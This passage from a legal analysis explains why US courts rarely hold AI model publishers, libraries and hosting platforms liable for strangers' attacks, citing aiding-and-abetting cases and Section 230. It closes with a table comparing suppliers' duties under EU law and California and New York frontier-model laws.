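American courts can also hold a supplier liable for knowingly helping someone else do wrong. The leading case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman from the Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law, arguing that the companies knew the group used their services to recruit but did too little to stop it.

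The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that the relatives had to show that the companies consciously took part in the attack and tried to help it succeed. Knowing that terrorists were among their billions of users was not enough, nor was failing to remove them. The Court weighed knowledge and assistance together, so a claimant with strong evidence of one needs less of the other. It also accepted that someone who sells unusually dangerous goods to a terrorist group might be liable.

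In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court applied similar reasoning to gun makers. Mexico argued that the manufacturers knew some dealers were selling to traffickers and kept supplying those dealers. The Court, again unanimous, said that being indifferent to a crime is different from wanting it to succeed. It also noted that Mexico hadn't identified particular criminal sales that the manufacturers had helped with.

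*Cox v. Sony* (2026) concerned an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated reports that they were pirating music. The Court ruled that the provider was liable only if it had encouraged the piracy or offered a service tailored to it. This copyright rule doesn't automatically apply to weapons or hacking, but it suggests that an American platform could leave harmful models online after receiving a list of them and not be liable for helping their users. A European platform that did the same could lose its protection from liability if the models were illegal.

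These cases make it very hard to sue EleutherAI or the PyTorch Foundation over a stranger's attack. A publisher of near-frontier weights would face more legal risk if it knew a particular group was preparing an attack and gave that group special help. If it put the weights online for everyone, a claimant would struggle to show that the publisher wanted any attack to succeed, even if it knew from its own tests that the model could assist one.

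A victim could instead claim that the supplier was itself negligent. The supplier need not have wanted to help the attacker, but the victim must show that it owed a duty of care, released the model carelessly, and could have foreseen this kind of harm. Courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's deliberate crime. A hosting platform would probably also invoke Section 230, the American law that protects websites from many claims over what their users post. That law applies more clearly to a stored file than to an answer a model writes on the platform's own computers.

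The table leaves out these lawsuits, because in principle a court could hold any supplier liable if it had knowingly helped an attacker.

| Supplier | EU AI Act | EU Digital Services Act | EU product liability | California and New York frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial dataset maker | No duty | No duty, unless it hosts other people's uploads | Probably none | No duty |
| Non-commercial library project | No duty | No duty | None | No duty |
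| Publisher of a small open-source model | Copyright policy and data summary, if the model counts as general-purpose | No duty | None if non-commercial | No duty |
| Company that publishes very large models | Risk assessment, testing and incident reports above the systemic-risk threshold | No duty | Possible, but untested | Safety plan and reports if above both the compute and revenue limits |
| Person who removes a model's refusals | No duty in practice, except for banned sexual-image tools | No duty | None if non-commercial | No duty |
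| Platform that stores other people's models | No duty as a model provider | Act on reports of illegal content; no general duty to search for it | Only in limited cases, such as when buyers think the platform is the seller | No duty |
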